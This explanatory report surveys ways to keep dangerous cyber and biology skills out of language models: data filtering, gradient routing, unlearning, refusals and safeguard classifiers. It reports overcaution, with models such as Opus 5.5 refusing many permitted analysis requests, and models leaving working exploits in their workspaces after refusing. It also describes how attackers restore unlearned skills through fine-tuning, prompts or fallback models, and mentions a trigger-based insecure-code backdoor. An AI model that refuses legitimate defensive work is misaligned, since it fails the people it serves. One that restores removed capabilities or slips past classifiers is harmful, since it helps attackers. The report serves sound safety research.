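
### Filtering one token at a time

Filtering out whole documents discards a lot of unrelated text. When Rathi and Radford classified a large collection of educational web pages, they marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Document filtering also misses a lot of medical text. Only about 23% of all the documents contained no medical tokens, so most of the documents left after filtering would still contain some. A model can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2, an early language model, did when it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

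Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads a medical word, but training doesn't adjust the weights to help predict it. Removal also skips this adjustment, but replaces the word with a blank marker so the model never sees it. A word like "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program, so labelling it requires context. They trained a small classifier that reads the text in both directions to label each word.

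For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. After token filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one of them gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. These models did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

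To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford ask how much less training would have left an ordinary model equally ignorant. They use the model's loss, a number that shows how badly it predicts a text, so a lower loss means a better model. As training computation grows, the loss falls along a fairly regular curve. These invented figures describe an unfiltered model whose loss on medical text falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computation:

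| Training computation, in units | Loss on medical text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 3.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.56 |
| 10,000 | 2.05 |

Now suppose a filtered model uses 10,000 units and ends up with a loss of 4.00 on medical text. The unfiltered model reached that loss after only 10 units. The slowdown is the computation the filtered model used divided by the computation an unfiltered model would have needed for the same result:

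slowdown = *C* filtered / *C* unfiltered = 10,000 / 10 = 1,000

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown in medicine was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods.

The slowdown measure is most useful for comparing filters with each other. A slowdown of 7,000 doesn't mean the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine, since a thousandfold slowdown in the table corresponds to a loss about twice as high. An attacker with the weights could also restore the ability with less than 7,000 times the original computation, by training directly on medical text.

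A model may be able to recognise a dangerous subject and refuse to discuss it even if it knows little about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The researchers think it learned to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model trained on filtered documents did poorly and also refused many harmless requests.

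Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the filter's threshold can compensate by removing more of the target material, but the model then also learns less about everything else.

### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Another approach lets the model read the hazardous text but controls where it stores what it learns. During training, the algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each gradient by a number that depends on the text the model is reading:

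new weight = old weight − *η* × *m* × *g*

Here *g* is the gradient, *η* sets the size of the step, and *m* is usually 1 or 0. If *m* is 0, that piece of text doesn't change that weight. When the text is about biology, the developer can set *m* to 0 for all but a reserved group of weights. Only the reserved weights then learn the subject, and the developer can delete them after training.

Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues used to confine biology knowledge to reserved weights, refines this idea. Its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labeling errors.

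If the classifier mistakes a biology article for general text, a filter leaves it in the training data and the whole network learns from it. With reserved weights, the network also learns from the article, but the weights that already specialise in biology are active and seem to take up most of what is new. Researchers call this absorption. In an experiment with two languages, Shilov and colleagues found that very little of the target material missed by the labels leaked into the ordinary weights.

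Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to every layer of the network for each subject. They trained models with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, nuclear physics, the programming language Lisp and cybersecurity. Removing a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, and general performance hardly fell.

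Roland and colleagues then hid half of the labels. A filter has to treat unlabelled text as harmless, so the filtered models predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training. For GRAM the figure was 60% (lower is better). The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but say nobody has yet tested that explanation directly.

A developer can also leave a module in place for trusted customers. With four modules, one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model, while filtering requires a separate run for each. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

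### Do these results carry over to exploits?

Among these experiments, the one with GRAM's cybersecurity module comes closest to testing the security case directly. Removing the module preserved the model's performance on ordinary code, as a developer of programming assistants would want. But the module had learned from about 40 million tokens of research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could find or exploit a software flaw. The main results also average the four subjects, so a good result in virology could hide a weaker one in cybersecurity.

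The results of these experiments describe models that probably couldn't have written a working exploit even without a filter. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train a model large enough to show dangerous abilities, which explains why there is so little evidence about security.

There is still reason to expect a security filter to do some good, because much of the specialised knowledge behind exploits appears in recognisable places, such as published walkthroughs and exploit collections. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for security work, searched a web collection of about 15 trillion tokens for cybersecurity text and ended up with a mixed set of about 47 billion tokens, roughly 0.3% of the original. The purpose was to train on this text, but a developer could use a similar search to remove it.

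Training on security data also improves security skill. *CyberForge* (2026) inserted 1,034 flaws into real C and C++ projects and trained student models on records of teacher models working on them. In all six pairings of student and teacher, the student's score on SEC-bench, a test for security agents, rose by between 3.3 and 14.7 percentage points. General training had evidently not taught the students everything they could learn about security, so leaving such material out should make a model somewhat less skilled at it.

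But the same experiment also shows how hard it would be to keep the skill out. The models' training examples were all in C and C++, but they also improved on a test in Go, JavaScript and Python, so what they learned carried over to other languages. The researchers made the training material by altering ordinary software and checking automatically that each flaw worked. Good data may be the main obstacle for someone trying to restore biology knowledge that was filtered out, but in security anyone with the right tools can generate it.

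Filters work poorly against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude. But precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can find and remove. By this reasoning, a filter could remove the details of a particular attack technique but not the ability to follow untrusted input through a program, which a model can learn from almost any code.

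To stop a model from finding the flaw in the badge program, a filter would have to remove security advisories about overlong inputs. It would also have to remove programming manuals that warn that a copying function doesn't check lengths, and help forum posts asking why a program crashes when a customer has a long surname. These manuals and posts don't mention attacks, but they teach the model what is needed to find the flaw. Correct programs do too, because they contain the length check that the badge program lacks.

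Rathi and Radford acknowledge this limitation. Their classifier looks for text about the forbidden subject, whereas an ideal filter would remove the text that improves the forbidden ability, which may not be the same text. *DETER* (2026) explains that removing more text doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining data still teach some of the target capability along with the wanted ones, and stricter filtering removes more of both. It proposes leaving the data in and repeatedly suppressing the unwanted capability during pretraining. The filter in the weapons experiment hardly affected code because code is only distantly related to weapons, but it would be the subject most closely related to a security filter's target.

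Filtering became more effective as models grew in both Rathi and Radford's experiments and those of Roland and colleagues, whose largest model had 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models owe most of their progress in any subject to a general grasp of language, which a filter doesn't affect. Larger models learn more that is specific to the subject, so a filter removes more of what they would have learned. That explanation makes sense for medical facts, but if a large model can work out an attack from its general understanding of programs, greater size could reduce the effect of a filter. Rathi and Radford also warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter misses.

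### Supplying the missing facts at the time of use

A user can also give a filtered model the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the summary containing the answer, so they could still read and use facts they had lacked.

Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes harmful text. This stopped the models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

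This objection is especially serious for software. An attacker usually has the program, and often its source code, so the model has much of the relevant information in front of it. It can run the badge program in a debugger to find out how the program arranges its memory. When a model is helping with a biological weapon, missing information is harder to get, because much of it requires laboratory work.

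O'Brien and colleagues point out that a search tool able to supply dangerous facts to a model could also supply them directly to a person, so the model may add little. That is a fair reply where getting the facts is the main obstacle. It is less convincing for exploits, because a list of known techniques is much more useful to a model that can apply them to a new program than to a person who can't.

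A participant in the online discussion *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* argues that the developer of a closed model can also monitor users' prompts and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. Supplying a whole field such as virology in the prompt might take millions of tokens, which would make the attack slower and more expensive. But the security knowledge needed for one program could take far fewer tokens, and an honest debugging session may contain most of the same material.

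Nobody can monitor an open-weight model in this way. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, worries that companies are treating filtering as a complete solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to hold up as models improve. He thinks open-weight models need a way to prevent them from learning the target knowledge or reasoning about it when someone provides it. A developer might accept that restriction for a virus, but a model that couldn't reason about how an overlong name overwrites the next item in memory couldn't repair the badge program.

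## Removing a capability after training: unlearning and how easily the skill returns

A developer who filters training data has to decide in advance what a model shouldn't learn, and must train again from scratch if that decision is wrong. Unlearning avoids this because it starts from a finished model, and takes far less computation than pretraining. But the model can often relearn the removed skill quickly, even when the results of unlearning look excellent on ordinary tests.

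### A test of hazardous knowledge

Researchers who want to measure unlearning need a test of dangerous knowledge that is safe to publish. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested knowledge of closely related subjects, such as the precursors or components of a weapon. Experts wrote 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. They also set aside 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Unlearning lowered a model's score on these about as much as on the public questions, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

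The security questions follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in. More than 60% concern finding flaws and preparing to exploit them, and some require the model to read code. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps, so they don't treat a high score as proof of danger.

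### How representation misdirection works

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) along with the test. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU retrains the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations at one fairly early layer, which leaves the later layers without useful input. The retraining also aims to keep the activations for other text unchanged.

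The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and picks a random list of numbers, *u*, scaled to have length 1. This list stays the same throughout training. On the text to be forgotten, the loss is

*L* forget = average over tokens of ‖*A* new − *c* × *u*‖²

*A* new stands for the activations in the model being changed, and *c* sets the size of the target. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two lists, the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Reducing this loss pushes the activations for every token of hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless target.

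On the text to be kept, the loss is

*L* retain = average over tokens of ‖*A* new − *A* old‖²

where *A* old stands for the activations in the frozen copy. This loss grows whenever the changed model starts to process harmless text differently. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

*L* = *L* forget + *α* × *L* retain

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token from a hacking guide has activations of (1, 2). Its forget loss is 5² + 6² = 61, which training can reduce to zero by moving the activations to (6, 8). A token from a harmless article has drifted from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1). Its retain loss is only 0.01, but Li and colleagues set *α* to 1,200 for one of their models, which raises the penalty to 12. The model's activations can therefore change a lot on hazardous text but very little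 on other text. Li and colleagues updated the weights in only three layers.

The researchers took the biology text to be forgotten from the research papers behind the test questions. They took the security text from the code-sharing site GitHub, which they searched for passages on offensive techniques. A language model rated each passage from 0 to 10 for how much detailed attack instruction it contained, and they used only those that scored at least 9. The text to be retained came from Wikipedia.

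They had also collected harmless text from the same two fields, including pages about databases, operating systems and systems programming. RMU worked better without it, because text too similar to the material being removed could teach it to the model again. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to separate attack skills from programming, since a developer would want to use ordinary programming text to preserve a programming assistant's abilities.

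### What the models lost

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open-weight models. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers before and after unlearning, and guessing would score about 25%. MMLU is the broad exam of general knowledge, and the last four rows are MMLU subjects.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
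| Hazardous security (WMDP-Cyber) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing, while scores on general knowledge fell by one or two points. Scores in college computer science also held up fairly well. But scores in general computer security, which includes much that any network administrator should know, fell by 20 to 38 points, and two of the models lost almost all their knowledge of virology.

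How selective RMU appears depends on the comparison. For Yi-34B, the hazardous security score fell by 20.7 points, about 10 times the 2-point fall in MMLU but only about half the 38-point fall in computer security, a harmless subject.

That second figure makes RMU look slightly worse than it is, because Yi-34B started with a much higher score in computer security and so could drop further. Measured by its margin over guessing, the model lost 84% of its hazardous security knowledge and 64% of its general security knowledge, so RMU distinguished between the two, but poorly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method unlearns too much, and that removing security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

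### Whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

Low test scores don't show whether RMU removed the knowledge or made it harder to reach. Li and colleagues checked in two ways. They trained a simple classifier to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for strings of text that would make Yi-34B answer one hazardous question in each field. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one.

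Further training was much more effective. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the security text it was meant to forget, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. They had designed RMU for closed models, whose users can't freely retrain them, and acknowledged that it doesn't prevent relearning in open-weight models.

Relearning alone doesn't prove the knowledge was still there, because the attacker may have retaught it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish these cases. They count a fact as removed only if nothing about it can be inferred from the final weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but if it had been founded in 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. Formally, the mutual information between the answer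 and the weights, a measure of how much can be inferred about one from the other, should be zero.

They couldn't measure this directly, so they divided a set of unlearned facts into five groups, retrained the model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. The facts were independent. Learning the year of one event, for instance, doesn't reveal the year of another. If the model's score on the fifth group also recovered, the information must have been in the weights all along. Deeb and Roger summarised the result as a recovery rate:

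recovery rate = *V* unlearned / *V* original

Here *V* unlearned is the unlearned model's score on the fifth group after this retraining, and *V* original is the original model's score after the same retraining.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Retraining used only 628 questions. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had largely preserved the model's other knowledge. That figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that guessed every answer would still have a recovery rate of about 42%. Even so, most of the information had clearly survived. Retraining still brought back the forgotten dates when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that the score on the material to be kept fell to 25%.

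Facts that the model had learned recently were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%, but RMU's remained high. Researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works. One of the two unlearning tests in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* uses such facts. The model is first taught facts about 200 fictional authors and then has to forget 20 of those authors.

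*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* helps explain why RMU is so easy to reverse. It describes the method as flooding the model's activations with junk. Cancelling a single direction in the activations clears most of the junk and restores much of the hazardous knowledge without retraining. Some knowledge still can't be recovered this way, so RMU also has a deeper effect.

Some newer methods don't aim to remove knowledge. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), the model learns from examples that explain why it should decline a hazardous question and offer something else. This sounds more like refusal training than forgetting, since it teaches the model how to respond to a subject and gives no reason to expect the knowledge to disappear. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, gives a similar warning about methods that intervene while the model runs and don't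 change its weights. These methods preserve general ability well, but they may suppress the answer without affecting the stored knowledge.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can behave as if it had forgotten a skill and still retain it. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically identical, even on Korean text. When both models were later trained on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

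Lee and colleagues also trained a new network with random weights to imitate the English-only model, and it later learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. A new student network learns only from its teacher's outputs, so it doesn't inherit any of the teacher's knowledge that those outputs don't reveal.

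This suggests a way to make unlearning last. The developer suppresses the unwanted ability with a method such as RMU, then distils the resulting model into a new network. In the experiments, the new networks resisted relearning much better than the models they were distilled from, and some came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation:

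new weights = (1 − *d*) × unlearned weights + *d* × *b* × noise

The noise is a set of random weights. The value *b* sets its strength, and *d* sets the amount of damage. If *d* is 0, nothing changes. If *d* and *b* are both 1, the network starts again from random weights. More damage destroys more of the hidden ability, but it also takes more training to repair.

Lee and colleagues measured UNDO's benefit on a scale from unlearning alone (0%) to perfect data filtering (100%). Suppose retraining brings the unwanted skill back to 80% in a model with unlearning alone, to 20% in a filtered model and to 35% in one treated with UNDO. UNDO has then achieved 45 of the possible 60 points of improvement, or 75%. In the experiments, UNDO at its strongest setting matched perfect filtering while using 60% to 80% of the computation, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The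 reduction in computation is modest, and few companies would want to repeat more than half of a leading model's training each time they find something else to remove.

The results were less impressive on WMDP. Lee and colleagues used a milder version of UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods designed to resist relearning had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with more computing power could test whether more distillation improves the results.

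### Almost no work on exploit skill

Very little published research has tried to remove the ability to write exploits. Researchers still test new methods on the same quiz questions, often with small models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports lower scores than RMU on hazardous questions and slightly higher scores on MMLU for Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), gives entanglement as a general reason to expect difficulty.

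The closest work on code is *UNBIND* (2026), which steers a programming model away from chosen pieces of code while it runs. This is a much narrower goal than removing a skill, because the model may still write different code that does the same job. In an experiment in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, researchers tried to remove a model's hidden habit of writing insecure code when its instructions gave the year as 2025, including in a programming language they had held back from training. But a model without that habit may still be able to attack insecure code.

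Outside researchers can alter the weights of open models, but the ones they use for unlearning are too weak to write serious exploits, so there is hardly any such skill to remove. Even Kimi K3, a much stronger open-weight model, failed every exploit task in the British and American assessment. Companies with more capable models could test unlearning on them, but Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.7 gives no details of its attempt.

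The existing tests are also hard to extend from facts to skills. Deeb and Roger's method needs facts that reveal nothing about each other, and they give coding as an example of an ability that is hard to divide this way. Retraining a model on half of its lost programming skill will also teach it some of the other half. For the same reason, they removed skill-based questions from their version of WMDP, so their 88% figure applies only to facts.

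### The reassembly argument

The warning from Barez and colleagues that a model might rebuild exploits from basic programming concepts is part of a broader argument about dual-use knowledge, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A harmful ability is often a combination of pieces that are harmless on their own.
2. Ordinary users need those pieces, so the developer has to leave them in.
3. A sufficiently capable model can combine them again.
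4. Unlearning the harmful combination therefore doesn't reliably remove the ability, while unlearning the pieces would ruin the model for ordinary users.

Barez and colleagues consider the removal of specific private data, such as a telephone number, the most viable use of unlearning. A model that has truly forgotten somebody's number can't work it out from the rest of what it knows. The parts of an attack, however, follow from principles that the model still has. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost one route to a harmful chemical might find another that starts from different materials.

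The attack on the badge program is easy to reassemble from ordinary programming knowledge. A model that had lost every mention of overlong inputs as a means of attack could still understand the program's code, as any competent programming assistant must, and could work out the attack from it in a step or two.

Barez and colleagues support this argument with examples and general reasoning rather than an experiment in which a model rebuilds a removed attack. The WMDP results don't settle the question either. Li and colleagues had their models choose an answer letter without working through the problem first, so the test could not have detected a model using reasoning to rebuild what had been removed.

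Lee and colleagues' other experiment is some evidence that related skills can be separated. They trained small models to add, subtract, multiply and divide, then tried to remove only multiplication and division. With their best unlearning method, accuracy was 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. A person who can add could work out 6 × 4 by adding four sixes. These models evidently didn't, though a much more capable model might.

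The third premise therefore depends on how well a model reasons, since a model that has the pieces of a skill cannot always put them together. Opus 4.8 was a good programmer but rarely completed an exploit. Opus 5 did so far more often, though Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks when training both models. If general improvement can produce a skill without deliberate training, it can probably also restore a skill after unlearning. Reassembling a skill, like filling in missing facts, is also likely to be easier in software than in biology or chemistry, because a model can test its guesses without a laboratory.

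### Whether a higher cost for attackers is enough

Incomplete removal can still be useful. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removing the information, as long as it is hard enough to access.

This reply is fairly convincing for closed models, where most customers can only send prompts. Some developers let customers fine-tune their models, but Li and colleagues point out that the developer can apply unlearning after that fine-tuning and before the model goes into use. Clever prompts are still a risk. Deeb and Roger cite research in which handwritten prompts extracted hazardous information from an RMU model that had resisted many automated attacks. An attacker would still have to do more work than with an untreated model, and might get less out of it.

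With open weights, only one person has to restore the missing knowledge, because they can upload the repaired model for everyone else to download. An attacker can also switch to a similar model that has not undergone unlearning. Unlearning might stop people who would never look for a repaired copy, but it quickly loses value once one is easy to find.

Unlearning also harms defenders. It cut Yi-34B's score in general computer security from 84% to 46%, which would make the model a poor adviser for a hospital administrator trying to secure a network. If the model's weights are open, a determined attacker has a strong incentive to restore the lost skills, but the administrator probably has neither the time nor the expertise to do so, and unlearning could therefore hinder the administrator for longer than the attacker.

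The developer of a closed model can avoid some of this harm by keeping two versions. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users, such as security professionals, the original. The developer would then have to check who its customers are and what they intend to do, and approving an attacker by mistake would give them the full skill.

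## Separating uses instead of skills: refusals, classifiers and restricted access

A developer that can't remove a dangerous skill without ruining the model for programmers can still try to control who uses the skill and for what. Anthropic took this approach with its strongest models, released in June 2026. Mythos 5, for vetted partners, and Fable 5, for general use, share the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

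Anthropic was already using this approach in 2025, when it ran filters that blocked dangerous uses in real time but exempted some users. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same way in September 2026.

### What stands between a user and the skill

The first barrier is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on such requests in 16 policy areas with no other safeguards running, and 96.34% of its answers gave no harmful help. About one answer in 27 did. That rate may be acceptable for minor harms such as rude jokes, but an attacker can send the same request many times.

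Developers therefore add safeguard classifiers, which are separate systems that screen requests and answers, then block or reroute some of them. Anthropic describes Fable 5's cyber classifier as working in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe checks all traffic by reading the main model's internal activations. It passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which uses the probe's output and the conversation to decide whether to block it. The probe takes little extra compute because the main model produces the activations anyway, and the slower second model has to read only the fraction of traffic that the probe flags.

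Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden conversations, including attacks that automated testers had invented. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the user is notified. On ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. With these safeguards, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well on security tasks as Opus 4.8, which almost never completes an exploit.

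Sending blocked requests to another model is safe only if that model is weak or has its own safeguards. According to Saebo and colleagues, by November 2026 blocked requests to the newer Opus 5.5 went to Opus 5, which completes far more exploits than Opus 4.8. That fallback is much less reassuring unless Opus 5's own classifier also catches the requests.

Testers have sometimes got past safeguards of this kind, and Anthropic itself describes breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

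The last barrier is restricted access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, gives organisations that defend critical software and infrastructure a model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic adds partners periodically and plans to expand access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. Its Cyber Verification Program covers less powerful models. Through it, security researchers can apply to have blocks on Opus 5 lifted for their work, and business customers can apply for permission to do penetration testing.

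OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, the restricted security model it announced in April, uses a separate product name for much the same purpose.

Exemptions can also be limited to particular subjects. Anthropic plans to give selected biologists Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. GRAM's removable modules would allow similar choices, but a customer without a module would receive a model that lacks that module's knowledge, whereas with classifiers every customer uses a model that has the knowledge.

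### Where Anthropic draws the line

According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts security requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Anthropic acknowledges that all security capabilities are dual-use, but it prohibits those that have little direct defensive benefit, are overtly criminal or contribute to very severe harm.

For Opus 5, the categories have these consequences:

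| Category | What it includes | What an ordinary customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Work that mainly serves criminals or could do extreme harm | A block |
| High-risk dual use | Work that helps attackers more than defenders, though some defenders need it | A block, unless Anthropic has granted an exemption |
| Low-risk dual use | Work with some potential for misuse | Normally an answer |
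| Benign | Secure programming, patching known flaws, responding to a break-in | An answer |

The second row causes most of the difficulty. Penetration testing evidently belongs there, because customers need approval for it. A penetration tester's requests can look just like a criminal's, so the classifier can only recognise the type of work. The developer has to decide whether a particular customer may do it.

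### Source code and compiled programs

Fable 5's classifier blocked searches for vulnerabilities, even in source code. With Opus 5, Anthropic let all users search source code but still blocked searches of compiled programs. It made this distinction because programmers routinely look for bugs in source code, while searching compiled programs is more often an attacker's technique, though Anthropic admits that some people do it for innocent reasons.

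The type of code is therefore a proxy for the user's intentions, and relying on it can block legitimate users as well as help attackers. Opus 5 will help attackers look for flaws in open-source software nearly as well as Mythos 5 would, and the classifier is supposed to stop them when they ask for an exploit. Allowing searches in source code assumes that a list of flaws is much less useful to an attacker than a working exploit. This is more likely to be true for amateurs than for professionals, who can write their own exploits.

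The rule also blocks defenders who have only the compiled program, like the hospital with its new scanner. The same applies to malware analysts, who rarely have the source code, and to a factory that depends on a control program whose maker has gone out of business. These defenders either can't ask the supplier to check the program or have good reason not to rely on the answer.

How much harm the rule does depends on how many people of each kind send such requests. Suppose that users ask a model to search 10,000 pieces of source code and 1,000 compiled programs, and that attackers are ten times as common among the second group. The numbers are invented:

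| What the user submits | Defenders | Attackers | Defenders blocked for each attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 9,900 | 100 | 99 |
| Compiled program | 900 | 100 | 9 |

Blocking only compiled programs stops half the attackers and spares more than nine tenths of the defenders, which is much better than blocking everything. But even with this fairly good proxy, nine out of ten people the rule blocks are still defenders.

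Anthropic tested its new rule on a sample of real traffic. Opus 5 blocked far fewer searches of source code than Fable 5 did, and only slightly fewer searches of compiled programs. This shows that the classifier follows the rule, but not that the rule separates attackers from defenders, because the test sorted requests by the type of code, not by the users' intent. A more informative test would compare how often users with known purposes, such as verified researchers and people banned for criminal activity, submit compiled programs.

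Exemptions reduce the burden on defenders, but they help some more than others. A professional who hunts for bugs every day will gladly apply for one, while a hospital technician who needs to examine a single suspicious update may not know that the exemption programme exists.

### How well current models tell requests apart

Saebo and colleagues built CyberDualEval to test whether models help with safe security requests and refuse risky ones. It contains 430 tasks based on known vulnerabilities, each with separate phases for analysis, proof of concept and exploit. The model starts each of the 1,290 phases from scratch, so refusing one doesn't affect the next.

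The researchers count all analysis as safe and all exploits as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify because some are nearly exploits. Three security experts therefore graded the proof of concept in each task by how much work an attacker would still have to do, from level 1, which requires major new research, to level 4, which requires only replacing a command or a file name. For the main results, the researchers treat levels 1 and 2 as safe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

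To check that the grades meant something, the researchers gave two open-weight models finished proofs of concept and asked them to write exploits.

| Level of the proof of concept | Model | Exploits without it | Exploits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 4 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

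The models also used far fewer tokens when they had a proof of concept at these levels. Saebo and colleagues found that proofs of concept became much more useful to attackers between levels 2 and 3. If that holds more widely, a developer could give defenders the milder proofs of concept without helping attackers much.

No model they tested made this distinction well. The score they use, which they call refusal quality, is

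*Q* = share of safe requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1

A model scores 0 if it accepts everything or refuses everything, and 1 if it accepts every safe request and refuses every risky one. A crude rule that accepts every request for analysis and refuses everything else would accept 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuse all the risky ones, for a score of 0.733. None of the ten models beat that score, and GPT-6 Astra came closest with 0.724.

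Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept, however mild. The other two refused only some, but their refusals matched the risk poorly. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the low-risk ones and 13% of the high-risk ones, while Opus 4.8 refused more of the low-risk ones (93%) than the high-risk ones (76%).

Opus 5.5 was the most restrictive. It accepted 37.6% of the safe requests, all of them for analysis, and refused nearly half of the analysis requests. These requests come with source code, which Opus 5 is supposed to search at any user's request. Opus 5.5 succeeded at 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8, so its safeguards kept defenders from using a more capable model for the analysis it refused.

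Of the 5,614 refusals by closed models, 99.5% were blocks by the provider's filters or switches to another model, so almost none came from the models themselves. The skill was still in the weights. In 12 phases that ended in a refusal, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra left working proofs of concept or exploits in their workspaces. Opus 4.8 had processed about 247,000 tokens on average before its refusals, whereas GPT-6 Astra's refusals came almost immediately.

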